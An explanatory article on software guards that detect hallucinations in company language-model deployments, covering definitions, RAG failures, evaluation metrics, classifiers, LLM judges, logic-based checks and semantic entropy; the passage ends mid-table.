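# AI guards that detect and filter hallucinations in company deployments

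## What is a hallucination guard, and why do companies want one?

A hallucination guard is software that checks what a language model has written before a person reads it or another program acts on it. Language models produce fluent text whether or not it is accurate, and some of it is false or has no basis in the documents a company gives them. Companies that use these models to answer customers, summarise records or draft reports therefore often add a guard. It may be a small classifier, another language model or both. Depending on how the company sets it up, the guard can pass an answer, flag it as doubtful, correct it or withhold it. The model whose output it checks is called the generator.

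In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia had to decide who was responsible for a chatbot's mistake. On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, a traveller who had already flown could still get the reduced bereavement fare by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the chatbot's reply linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which ruled out requests made after travel was complete. Moffatt applied within a week of booking, exchanged emails with the airline for months, and then filed a claim.

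Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

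The C$812 at stake would not justify buying software on its own, but the same reasoning would apply to every other customer who relied on the same wrong answer, which gives companies a reason to check answers before they go out. Rivers did not spell out what reasonable care would have looked like, so the ruling gives no assurance that a guard would have been enough. The ruling also does not establish that a language model was at fault, although people often retell the case that way. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it ran. A language model may have invented the 90-day rule, which a guard might well catch, or a scripted bot may have repeated a rule that somebody had typed in wrongly, which a guard might well miss.

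### Truth and support

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". This definition contains two separate tests, whether a claim is true and whether the source text supports it. The source text is the documents or records that the answer should rest on, and a claim it supports is called grounded. In the broad sense, a hallucination is a statement presented as fact that fails either test.

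The tests come apart easily. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) has an example about the year of Google's founding, which was 1998, and it stretches to all four combinations:

| Year in the source text | Year in the answer | True? | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1998 | yes | yes |
| 2001 | 2001 | no | yes |
| 2001 | 1998 | yes | no |
| 1998 | 2001 | no | no |

If a document gives the wrong year, 2001 instead of 1998, a guard that only compares the answer with the source text will pass the false answer "2001" and flag the true answer "1998".

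Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the input sentence, to summarisation, where it meant unsupported content, and later to any fluent falsehood. In one of the paper's examples, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and, when asked for the address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. Summarisation researchers might call that a hallucination, but researchers who work on general question answering might not. Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose that researchers specify, for every test of hallucination, what they treat as the truth and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Otherwise, they point out, nobody can tell what a claimed 40% reduction in hallucinations means. It is worth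 asking anyone who sells a guard for the same details.

An answer can fail to be grounded by contradicting the source text or by adding to it. Research papers such as *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) call contradictions intrinsic hallucinations and additions extrinsic hallucinations, though some authors use "extrinsic" differently. In Liu and colleagues' example of a contradiction, a news article reports that a company missed analysts' revenue expectations, but the model writes in its summary that the company exceeded them. In Alansari and Luqman's example of an addition, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* but adds that the manuscript was complete in 1797, which may be true but isn't in the reference text.

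Definitions of hallucination differ mostly over additions, because some additions are true and useful. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had trained annotators mark up one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. In an example from outside that exercise, a model correctly added the year, 2016, to a summary of an article about a London mayoral election that gave no date. The researchers argued that a summary may contain such background knowledge as long as it is correct, but over 90% of the additions in their sample were wrong. That figure is weak evidence about current models, but the disagreement over whether to allow correct additions remains. Liu and colleagues would label a claim "unknown" if nobody can check it against the chosen reference, and would not count it as a hallucination, while a strict groundedness guard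 would flag it. Two guards can therefore disagree about the same sentence even when both work as designed. An airline would probably want the strict definition for refund rules and could accept a looser one for sightseeing tips.

### Why giving the model documents is not enough

A language model's training data does not reliably include an airline's current refund policy. Companies usually supply this information through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search step finds relevant passages in the company's documents, the system adds them to the model's input along with the question, and the model then writes its answer.

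This reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) notes that a generator may ignore, distort or overgeneralise from the retrieved text, even when it has the right passage. Research reviewed in *EvidenceRL* (2026) attributes this partly to competition between the documents and what the model memorised in training. When the two conflict, models often use the memorised version. For example, a model that has learned many airlines' refund rules might give the common rule instead of this airline's unusual one. Long inputs make the problem worse because the model can overlook a relevant passage among the others.

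Sometimes the search step causes the error because the passages it finds do not contain the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, separated these cases from those where the model misreads the passages. They call a context sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer to the question from it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, since there is a Paris in Texas, but adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The large models they tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did well with sufficient context but still made some errors, which better search alone could not have fixed. With insufficient context, the models often gave a wrong answer when they should have declined to answer. Yet the best models were still right 35 to 62% of the time with insufficient context,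 so a guard that blocked every such answer would have blocked many correct ones. These rates are for 2024 models and will have changed since.

The documents can also be wrong, so "a model can be well grounded and still be wrong", as Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *RAG-Stress*. They tested newer models on questions that a model could answer correctly without documents. They edited one statement in a supporting passage so that it backed a specific wrong answer, then counted how often the model switched to that answer. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-5.6 switched about 20% of the time under an instruction to treat the documents as the main source of truth, and 8 to 9% of the time under an instruction that let it rely on its own knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 switched 13 to 19% of the time under the first instruction and 3 to 8% under the second.

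The researchers planted these errors, so the percentages measure how models react to a bad document, not how often companies have bad documents. Still, a company wants the generator to follow its refund policy page over anything learned in training, but the instruction to do so also lets the page's mistakes into the answer. A guard that checks the answer against the same page will find it fully supported.

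### One question, from customer to reply

Suppose an airline runs a RAG system with a guard, and a customer asks whether the bereavement discount is still available after the flight. The search step returns the passage on bereavement travel from the airline's policy pages, which rules out requests after travel. The generator uses the question and the passage to draft three claims: that the airline has reduced fares after a death in the immediate family, that customers can apply up to 90 days after the ticket's issue, and that refunds arrive within two weeks.

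The draft then goes to the guard instead of the customer. The guard compares the draft with the question and the retrieved passage, using one of several methods. It returns a verdict or a risk score for the whole answer or for each claim, and some guards also identify the wording at fault. Here a good guard would find that the passage supports the reduced fares, contradicts the 90-day rule and doesn't mention the two-week promise. The company sets a rule for what to do with the result, such as delivering the answer, attaching a warning, sending the draft back for correction or handing the customer to an employee.

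If the search step had returned an outdated page that allowed late requests, the guard would have passed the 90-day rule, and the customer would have been in Moffatt's position.

### Counting a guard's mistakes

A guard can err by letting a hallucination through or by flagging a good answer, and a single score can hide either mistake. Take 100 answers, of which 10 contain a hallucination and 90 are good, and an invented guard with these results:

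| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Good answers | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate, or how often the generator hallucinates before any guard acts, is 10%. The guard's catch rate, which research papers call recall or the true positive rate, is the share of hallucinations it flags, 8 out of 10 or 80%. Its false alarm rate is the share of good answers it wrongly flags, 9 out of 90 or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations, 8 out of 17 or 47%. So an employee who reviews the flagged answers will find nothing wrong with more than half of them, even though a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% sound good.

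A guard's precision depends heavily on how often the generator hallucinates. If the generator hallucinated in only 1% of answers and the guard kept the same catch rate and false alarm rate, then in 1,000 answers the guard would catch 8 hallucinations and raise 99 false alarms, a precision of about 7%. As the generator improves, a larger share of the guard's alarms are false, unless the guard improves too.

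Plain accuracy is also misleading, because a guard that never flags anything would correctly classify 90 of the 100 answers in the table. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of hallucinations caught and the share of good answers passed. The guard in the table scores 85%, the average of 80% and 90%, while the guard that never flags anything scores 50%, the same as guessing.

All of these figures are for one fixed threshold, the risk score above which the guard flags an answer. Lowering the threshold catches more hallucinations but also raises more false alarms. AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the guard gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good answer. The table has 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs, so an AUROC of 0.9 would mean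 that the guard ranks 810 of them correctly. Random guessing would score 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing guards, but a company has to pick one threshold, and AUROC does not show how many good answers the guard will block at that threshold.

### Guardian agents

Buyers often encounter guards under the name "guardian agents", a term coined by the analyst firm Gartner, according to IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026). An agent here is an AI system that takes actions, such as issuing a refund, as well as writing text. In October 2024, Gartner (2024) predicted that companies would demand guardian agents that would "autonomously track, oversee, or contain the results of AI agent actions".

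Gartner's *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI*, an early description of guardian agents, divides their development into three phases. The quality control phase covers whether an AI system produces the expected output with the expected accuracy. In the observation phase, guardian agents explain and monitor how the system works, and in the protection phase they shut down systems that go wrong. Hallucination checking belongs to quality control, although a guard that withholds an answer also provides some protection. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) divided guardian agents by use into reviewers, which check content for accuracy, monitors and protectors.

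By February 2026, when Gartner published its first market guide to guardian agents, the focus was on what agents do. According to the guide, as quoted by the software vendor Orchid Security in an article for The Hacker News (2026), guardian agents "supervise AI agents, helping ensure agent actions align with goals and boundaries". The required features fall into three areas: tracing what each agent does, continuously evaluating whether it remains secure and compliant, and inspecting its actions and outputs as it runs. Checking for false statements is at most one part of the third area. Orchid Security, which sells its own product, lists five principles for using agents safely. They cover identity, permissions and audit trails, but not whether what an agent writes is true. A company could therefore buy a guardian agent that doesn't check for hallucinations.

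Gartner described deployments at that point as "mainly prototypes or pilots". The guide, as quoted by IT Brew, also cautioned that supervisory agents "could inadvertently introduce new errors" without independent safeguards.

### The reliability gap

Gartner's main argument for guardian agents is that AI systems will soon produce more than a company's staff can review, so other AI systems must do some of the checking. A company will hand over that work only if it trusts the results. The missing trust can be measured as the reliability gap, which is the difference between a system's error rate and the error rate at which the company would let it work unsupervised.

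In the table of 100 answers, the error rate is 10% before the guard acts. If the company withholds everything the guard flags, it delivers 83 answers, 2 of which are hallucinations. The escape rate, meaning the share of delivered answers that are hallucinations, is therefore 2.4%. For a company that would tolerate 1%, the gap between the actual and tolerated rates shrinks from 9 percentage points to 1.4, so an employee still has to read the answers. A company that would tolerate 3% is now within its limit. If it still has employees read every answer, the reason is something other than the error rate, and a better guard will not help. Both companies also need someone to handle the 17 withheld answers, 9 of which were fine.

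The system's error rate and the rate the company can tolerate are both hard to measure. The company has to measure the first on its own questions and count false answers as well as unsupported ones, because a customer given a wrong refund rule is misinformed even if the rule was in a document. The tolerable rate depends on the task, since a wrong opening time does less harm than a wrong refund rule. A company may never have written down a tolerable rate, but it can use the error rate it already accepts from employees who do the same job, if it has measured that.

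## How does a guard check an answer against its source?

A guard that checks groundedness usually splits the answer into claims, finds the parts of the source text that bear on each one, scores how well they support it, and combines the scores into a verdict. Gerner, Madvil and colleagues (2025) describe one such procedure step by step in *Grounded in Context*. They work for Deepchecks, which sells the procedure as part of its AI evaluation software.

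Suppose the airline's chatbot drafts this reply: "I'm sorry for your loss. We offer reduced fares after a death in the immediate family. You can apply within 90 days of buying your ticket. You will need to give us the name of the funeral home." In this made-up example, the source text has three passages:

- **A.** We offer reduced fares to customers who travel because of a death in the immediate family.
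- **B.** Customers must request the reduced fare before they travel. We do not give refunds after travel is complete.
- **C.** To request the fare, customers must tell us the name of the deceased and of the funeral home.

The guard first cuts the reply into pieces. Gerner and colleagues allow up to 60 tokens per piece (a token is a word or part of a word), which leaves almost every sentence whole. A small classifier then discards pieces that make no factual claim, such as titles and greetings, leaving three claims in this reply. Without this step, the guard might flag "I'm sorry for your loss", since nothing in the policy supports it.

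The guard also cuts up the source text and retrieves the most relevant pieces for each claim, much as a RAG system retrieves passages for a question. Gerner and colleagues need this step because their scoring model can process only 512 tokens at a time, and a company's documents are far longer. The scoring model then estimates the probability that a passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage has to accept the claim too. The scores might look like this:

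| Claim | Most relevant passage | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The airline offers reduced fares after a death in the immediate family | A | 0.97 |
| Customers can apply within 90 days of buying the ticket | B | 0.05 |
| Customers need to give the name of the funeral home | C | 0.93 |

The three scores average 0.65. A guard that averages them and passes anything above 0.5 would deliver the reply, including the 90-day rule, while a guard that uses the lowest score, 0.05, would block it. A single false claim also lowers the average less in a longer answer. For example, nine well-supported claims at 0.95 and one false claim at 0.05 average 0.86.

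Judging an answer by its lowest-scoring claim has the opposite problem, because every extra claim is another chance for a false alarm. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small fact-checking model of the same name, mentions biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 separate facts. If a guard wrongly flags 2% of good claims, and its mistakes are independent, this rule will block 6% of flawless answers with three claims and 45% of those with thirty.

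Gerner and colleagues compromise by giving low scores extra weight in the average. They do not publish the weights, so a customer cannot work out how low a single claim has to score before the whole answer fails. Deepchecks is stricter with its overall grade, which also covers qualities such as relevance and completeness, and gives a negative grade after one failure (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2026, *Deepchecks*).

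### Errors in splitting and searching

A sentence can contain more claims than it seems to. In an example from *MiniCheck*, a one-sentence summary of an interview reports that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. The sentence contains four claims, because the airlines' argument and the experts' disagreement each apply to both weather and labour. In the interview, the expert rejected the airlines' excuse about labour but accepted the one about weather. The claim that experts disagree about weather is therefore unsupported, and a guard that scores the sentence as a whole could easily miss it.

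Splitting every sentence into single facts helps, but it requires many comparisons. Each of those short biographies needs 130 to 205 if every fact is checked against five documents. Splitting can also remove context that a claim depends on. Nobody can check "It must reach us before you travel" without knowing what "it" is, so some guards first rewrite such sentences to stand on their own.

The guard's search can fail in the same ways as the search step of a RAG system. Gerner and colleagues acknowledge that their 512-token limit forces them to retrieve few passages per claim, which makes them more likely to miss the right one. A correct claim then looks unsupported. An incorrect claim can also pass, for instance when a policy states a rule in one paragraph and the exception in another, and the guard retrieves only the rule.

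Guards also differ in how they check a claim against several documents. *MiniCheck* counts a claim as supported if at least one document supports it. This is reasonable for a set of encyclopedia articles, but riskier for a company that has left last year's refund policy online beside the current one, because a claim that matches only the old policy could pass.

### Trained classifiers

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one text supports another. A model trained for it typically chooses between three labels: the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or is neutral, meaning it does neither. Many guards merge the last two labels into one, "unsupported".

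One such classifier is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) from Vectara, a company that sells RAG software. HHEM is a cross-encoder, a model that processes the source text and the answer together and returns one number between 0 and 1. It can score a whole response without splitting it. In its own tests, Vectara treated answers that scored 0.5 or less as hallucinations. The open version is small enough to run on a desktop computer's processor, and Vectara reports that it checks about 2,000 tokens of source and answer combined there in under 1.5 seconds.

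An HHEM score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the answer is grounded only if the score is calibrated, meaning adjusted to match how often the model is right. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the score as a probability, but Vectara advertises calibration as an improvement in its commercial version, so the open model's scores may not be calibrated.

A classifier learns from examples of supported and unsupported claims. If the supported claims nearly repeat a sentence of the document, it learns little more than to compare words. *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to produce harder examples. Each claim was broken into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only in combination. For example, "The ticket office keeps the same hours as the main hall" and "The main hall opens every day" together support the fact that the ticket office opens on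 Sundays. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences as a supported example, and wrote it again with one sentence missing as an unsupported example.

A second method started from real documents. GPT-4 summarised part of a document in one sentence, and the researchers deleted the document's sentences one at a time to find which deletions left the summary unsupported. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. Training on these and 21,000 more from an existing inference dataset brought a model with 770 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to roughly GPT-4's accuracy at the time. The training forced the model to check every fact in a sentence, so sentences no longer had to be split into facts first.

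HHEM and MiniCheck return a score without a reason, so an employee reviewing a flagged answer learns that something in it is probably wrong, but not what. Token-level detectors mark the unsupported words. vLLM is a software project for running language models, and its *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, a token-level detector developed for the project. In its example, a database lookup shows that the Eiffel Tower was built from 1887 to 1889 and is 330 metres tall, but the generator gives the date as 1950 and the height as 500 metres. HaluGate labels each token as supported or unsupported, joins neighbouring unsupported tokens into phrases, and returns "1950" and "500 meters".

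Marking individual words is difficult, and HaluGate's detector had an F1 score of only 0.59 on its own. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and catch rate. It is high only if both are high, but a low score doesn't show which of the two is the problem. HaluGate's detector misses nearly half of hallucinations, and about a third of its flags are false. The invented guard in the earlier table of 100 answers has the same F1, but it misses a fifth of hallucinations and more than half of its flags are false.

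HaluGate passes each phrase its detector marked to a natural language inference model. It reports an error if the source contradicts the phrase, reports the phrase as unverifiable if the source neither supports nor contradicts it, and drops the flag if the source supports it. This removes some false alarms and gives the reviewer a reason for each remaining flag, but it cannot catch hallucinations that the detector missed.

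### LLM judges

A company can also use a general language model instead of a specialised classifier to check answers. It gives this LLM judge the source text, the answer and grading instructions. Current models accept long inputs, so the judge can often process the whole policy, including its exceptions, instead of a few retrieved passages. The company can also set the strictness in plain words, for example by asking for stricter checks on refund rules than on sightseeing tips.

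The usual objections to judges are bias, inconsistency, delay and cost. vLLM says that judges prefer answers in certain positions, longer answers and answers in a style like their own, and that they give different verdicts on the same input. It puts the delay at two to five seconds for GPT-4, compared with at most 162 milliseconds in nearly all cases for HaluGate, and the cost of GPT-4 at one to three cents per request. Gerner and colleagues add that judges can favour documents near the start of a list and that a change in the prompt can change the result. Both teams are promoting an alternative to judges, and the prices are for an old model.

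Some of these biases matter less for a guard than for other uses. For example, a preference for the first of two answers does no harm when the guard grades only one. Inconsistency still matters, because a customer who asks the same question twice might get an answer the first time and a refusal the second.

### Small models that justify their verdicts

Some developers train a language model specifically to grade. Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, mention two of these models. Lynx comes in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 has 8 billion, answers yes or no, and can write out its reasoning first if the user turns that on. Bergeron works at Banque de Luxembourg, and the team wanted something smaller that a bank could run on its own machines and that would give staff a reason for each verdict. Their model, HalluGuard, has 4 billion parameters.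 It reads a document and a claim, reasons in writing, labels the claim "grounded" or "hallucinated", and justifies the label by citing the document. (An unrelated method published in January 2026 is also called HalluGuard.)

The researchers needed many claims with well-argued verdicts to train it, and other language models wrote almost all of this material. The researchers sampled 250,000 web pages and removed duplicates, unsafe text and low-quality pages, which left 86,024. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, rewrote each page in one of 18 styles, such as a formal letter or a meeting summary, because company documents rarely read like web pages. It then wrote one claim per document. Half of the claims were grounded in the document, a quarter contradicted it, and a quarter added something it did not contain.

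Next came the verdicts. Two models from the Qwen3 family, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, each judged every claim and explained why. The researchers assumed that the large model would do better, so they marked its answer as the preferred one and the small model's as the rejected one. They then removed the cases where this assumption looked doubtful:

| Step | Examples left |
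|---|---|
| One claim per document | 86,024 |
| Keep only claims that the large model labelled as intended | 83,020 |
| Keep only pairs in which two other models both chose the large model's answer | 75,360 |

The researchers did not tell the two other models, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2, which answer was preferred. As a further check, two human annotators compared 100 pairs, also without being told. They agreed with each other on 75 pairs and chose the large model's answer in 71 of those.

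Finally, the researchers tuned Qwen3-4B on the 75,360 pairs using odds ratio preference optimisation, which trains the model to produce the preferred answer and, in the same step, makes the rejected answer less likely by comparison. They adjusted only about 33 million parameters, and the run took 16 hours on one graphics processor, so a bank could plausibly repeat it on its own documents.

Tuning improved accuracy only slightly. Averaged over several test sets, balanced accuracy rose from 73.8% for the untuned Qwen3-4B to 75.7%, and the version that Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) published as *HalluGuard* reached 77.1%. Written reasoning made more difference. When the researchers turned it off in the tuned model, the score fell to 67.6%. When they trained the model only to imitate the preferred answers, without the comparison, it scored 48.1%, slightly worse than guessing. They counted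 any answer in the wrong format as an error, which may explain part of that result.

Llama 3.3 wrote the contradictory claims in the training data under instructions to make them "identifiable as incorrect upon a quick read", so they differ from the hallucinations that get past a busy employee. Bergeron and colleagues accept that synthetic claims may not capture the subtleties of real ones, and they recommend using HalluGuard to assist human reviewers, not replace them. Its justifications suit that use because a reviewer can look up the cited passage and see whether it fits. GPT-4o rated the justifications about as highly as those of the 32-billion-parameter model, but a relevant, well-written justification can still support the wrong verdict.

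### Matching figures and adding them up

Ordinary code can detect some errors without a language model. If a generator reports the total of an invoice, the code can search the invoice for that number. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes this check as part of HALO, a layered system from the researchers' employer, the vendor FlowX.AI. In the paper's example, a document has the amount €1,234.56 printed after the words "Total Due:". The code runs four tests on the amount that the generator extracts and adds up the fixed weights of the tests the amount passes. The first two columns of results below come from the paper. The third applies the paper's weights to a generator that reports the subtotal by mistake.

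| Test | Weight | Correct total, €1,234.56 | Swapped digits, €1,243.56 | Subtotal reported as total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact figure appears in the document | 0.30 | pass | fail | pass |
| It appears next to the expected label | 0.40 | pass | fail | fail |
| It has the format of an amount of money | 0.15 | pass | pass | pass |
| It is in a plausible range | 0.15 | pass | pass | pass |
| **Score** | | **1.00** | **0.30** | **0.60** |

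Two swapped digits look plausible to a reader, but they lower the score to 0.30. The subtotal is a real figure from the invoice and scores 0.60, so whether the guard catches it depends on the threshold. HALO also checks figures against each other. The line items should add up to the subtotal, the tax should reconcile with the total, and the invoice date should come before the due date. These tests can catch a wrong figure even when it appears in the document.

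Matching is much less useful for prose, because a correct answer may use none of the document's words and a wrong one may use nearly all of them. Răduță and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method, not the commercial product, on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a public collection of model answers in which human annotators have marked the unsupported parts. Matching had an F1 of 0.776 on answers that describe a structured record, but only about 0.34 on summaries and answers to questions, which are both free text. The researchers conclude that matching is a strong detector for data with a clear structure.

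Their figures support a weaker conclusion. They imply that about 64% of the structured-record answers contained a hallucination and that matching flagged about 94% of all the structured-record answers. Flagging every answer would have scored an F1 of about 0.78. A table by Gerner and colleagues shows that an early LLM judge got the same result on this task, with a catch rate of 100% and a precision of 64%. On the free-text answers, where hallucinations were rarer, flagging everything would have scored between 0.30 and 0.37. Most of the gap between the F1 scores of 0.776 and 0.34 therefore comes from how often the generators hallucinated.

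AUROC is a fairer measure here because it does not depend on the base rate. Guessing scores 0.5, while matching scored 0.667 on structured records and about 0.57 on free text, so it works only a little better on structured records. The test may still underestimate how well matching would work for the invoice check. In RAGTruth the generators wrote prose from a record, whereas the invoice generator pulls single values out of a document. Those values should be easier to match, but the test did not measure this.

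### Translating a policy into logic

A refund policy is largely a set of conditions, and a language model can lose track of how they interact. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a guard that works out these interactions with a solver, a program that determines what follows from a set of logical formulas. AWS advertised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), when it made the product generally available in August 2025.

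Before the guard checks answers, a language model turns the company's policy into variables and rules, which an employee can review. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a parental leave policy. The variables record whether an employee works full-time, how many months they have worked, and whether they are eligible for leave. The rule is that anyone who works full-time and has worked for more than 12 months is eligible.

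After the chatbot answers an employee's question, several language models independently translate the question and answer into the same variables. Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months of service asks whether they qualify for parental leave and the chatbot says yes. The translation is "full-time: true, months: 18, eligible: true". The solver confirms that eligibility follows from the rule and returns "valid". It would return "invalid" if the rules contradicted the answer and "satisfiable" if they neither proved nor contradicted it. If an answer contains several claims, the whole answer gets the worst result.

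The solver applies the rules exactly as written. If the employee had worked for only six months and the chatbot answered no, the result would be "satisfiable", because the rule only defines who is eligible. Most people who read such a policy would assume that it excludes everyone else, but the solver will not exclude them until someone adds a rule for that.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, gives an example where this exactness helps. A park charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can cover up to half of the fee with credits, which cost $0.60 per dollar of value and come in batches of five, but anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off. Visitors also pay a 10% tax on the final amount they spend. A senior with $35.40 asks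 whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot answers no.

Without credits, the chatbot's "no" is right. The $37.50 fee, less 40% and plus $10, comes to $32.50, or $35.75 with tax, which is over budget. With credits, the discount shrinks to 25% and the fee rises to $38.125, but the visitor can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9. Adding the remaining $23.125 in cash brings the expense to $32.125, or about $35.34 with tax, six cents under budget. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both labeled the chatbot's "no" correct and produced plausible reasons. The solver returned "satisfiable" and produced one scenario in which the visitor gets in and one in which they don't. Newer models may well get this example right, but they would also need to get every other combination of rules right.

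The solver's result is mathematically guaranteed to be correct if the translation is correct. Language models produce the translation, which has no such guarantee. AWS describes several ways it can fail. If a variable is described only as "how long the employee has worked", the models may not convert "2 years" into 24 months. They may also leave out part of the text because no variable exists for it. In AWS's example, someone claims they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for fake notes, the answer can come back as valid. AWS lists the untranslated words alongside the result, but the company has to look at them.

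The rules can be wrong too, because a language model extracted them from the policy. AWS provides a report that links each rule to the sentences it came from, but someone who knows the policy still has to read the report.

To catch bad translations of an answer, AWS measures what share of the translating models agree. In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), all but one of whom work at AWS, studied how reliable such agreement is. They had a model translate each text ten times and used a solver to group translations with the same meaning. When one group dominated, it was probably correct, but as the translations scattered, the correct one was more often in a smaller group. Agreement is a useful signal, but models that misread a sentence in the same way will also agree.

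Hou and colleagues also found the task hard for small models. Their best 7-billion-parameter model, tuned for translation, produced a formula exactly equivalent to the reference on the first attempt in 44% of cases, and at least once in ten attempts in 55%. The texts came from a general logic benchmark, not from company policies, and larger models may do better. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a solver rather than a language model to judge translations. It derives the possible readings of a sentence from fixed linguistic rules, and the solver tests whether the translation matches one of them.

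The AWS product does not certify an answer when its translation is doubtful, which can leave most good answers uncertified. An and colleagues tested it on 1,131 good answers, which followed from the rules, and 558 bad ones, which did not. When translations from three models all had to agree, it certified 169 of the good answers (15%) and 10 of the bad ones. A company that withheld every uncertified answer would catch 98% of the bad answers but block 85% of the good ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as an LLM judge with extended reasoning, approved 55% of the good answers and 9% of the bad ones.

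An and colleagues' headline result is a "soundness" of more than 99%. They define soundness as the share of all decisions that are not wrongful certifications, so a guard that never certified anything would score 100%. Of the 179 answers the product certified, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18. That is a good result for a difficult task, but a company that reads "mathematically rigorous guarantees" might expect every certified answer to be correct.

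### A grounding check as a cloud product

AWS also sells a more conventional check, which needs no rules or variables. It is part of Bedrock, the AWS service for running language models, and AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* explains how to set it up. The company supplies the source text, the user's question and the generator's response. The check then scores the response on grounding (how well the source supports it) and relevance (how well it addresses the question). The company sets a threshold between 0 and 0.99 for each score, and Bedrock replaces any response that scores below either threshold with a message the company has chosen. The company can also have Bedrock report the scores without blocking anything.

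AWS illustrates the two scores with a source text that says London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan. If a user asks for the capital of Japan, the answer "London" gets a low grounding score. The answer "London is the capital of the UK" gets a low relevance score, although it is true and grounded. AWS says the filter detects both as hallucinations, which is a broader use of the word than most researchers would accept. A company that wants to know how often its generator makes things up should count blocks for low grounding separately from blocks for low relevance.

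In another AWS example, a bank's source text lists 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments, but the generator reports it as the card's transaction charge. A plain search for the number would find it in the source and miss the error, whereas a grounding check should detect that it belongs to a different fee.

Bedrock treats several source documents as one text, so a claim can draw on two of them together. MiniCheck requires a single document to support the whole claim, so someone would have to join the documents first. Bedrock also checks relevance. It processes long responses in chunks and counts the whole response as relevant if any one chunk is.

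Companies can choose between two versions of the check. The Classic version lowers the grounding score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences and polite phrases. The Standard version is meant for responses that contain reasoning or conversation. The same response can score differently in each, so AWS advises companies to test their thresholds on their own data before they switch. The Classic version could block a helpful reply because it opens with condolences. Deepchecks avoids this problem by discarding such sentences before the check.

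The guard also limits the source text to 100,000 characters and the response to 5,000. That is ample for a customer's question about refunds, but a company that wants to check a twenty-page report has to split it into pieces and decide for itself whether to hold up the whole report if one piece fails.

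## How can a guard find errors when there is no source to check against?

A groundedness check needs a source text, and many answers don't have one. A customer might ask the airline's chatbot how long before departure the bag drop closes at a foreign airport. If the airline's documents don't cover that airport, the generator may answer from what it learned in training, leaving the guard nothing to compare the answer with. The guard then has to look for signs that the generator is guessing, or find its own evidence.

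### Asking the same question again

A language model picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. The replies should agree if it learned the answer well in training, but they tend to differ if it is guessing. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues asked a model what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes named the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

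Different wording doesn't always mean a different answer, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" say the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore group the replies by meaning. Two replies belong together if each entails the other, given the question. Semantic entropy measures how widely the replies spread over these groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of replies in one group, ln is the natural logarithm, and the sum runs over all groups. The full version calculates p from the probabilities that the model gave its tokens, but simply counting replies works about as well. Suppose the guard asks about the bag drop ten times:

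| Replies | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten say 60 minutes | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
| Eight say 60, one says 45, one says 90 | −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.64 |
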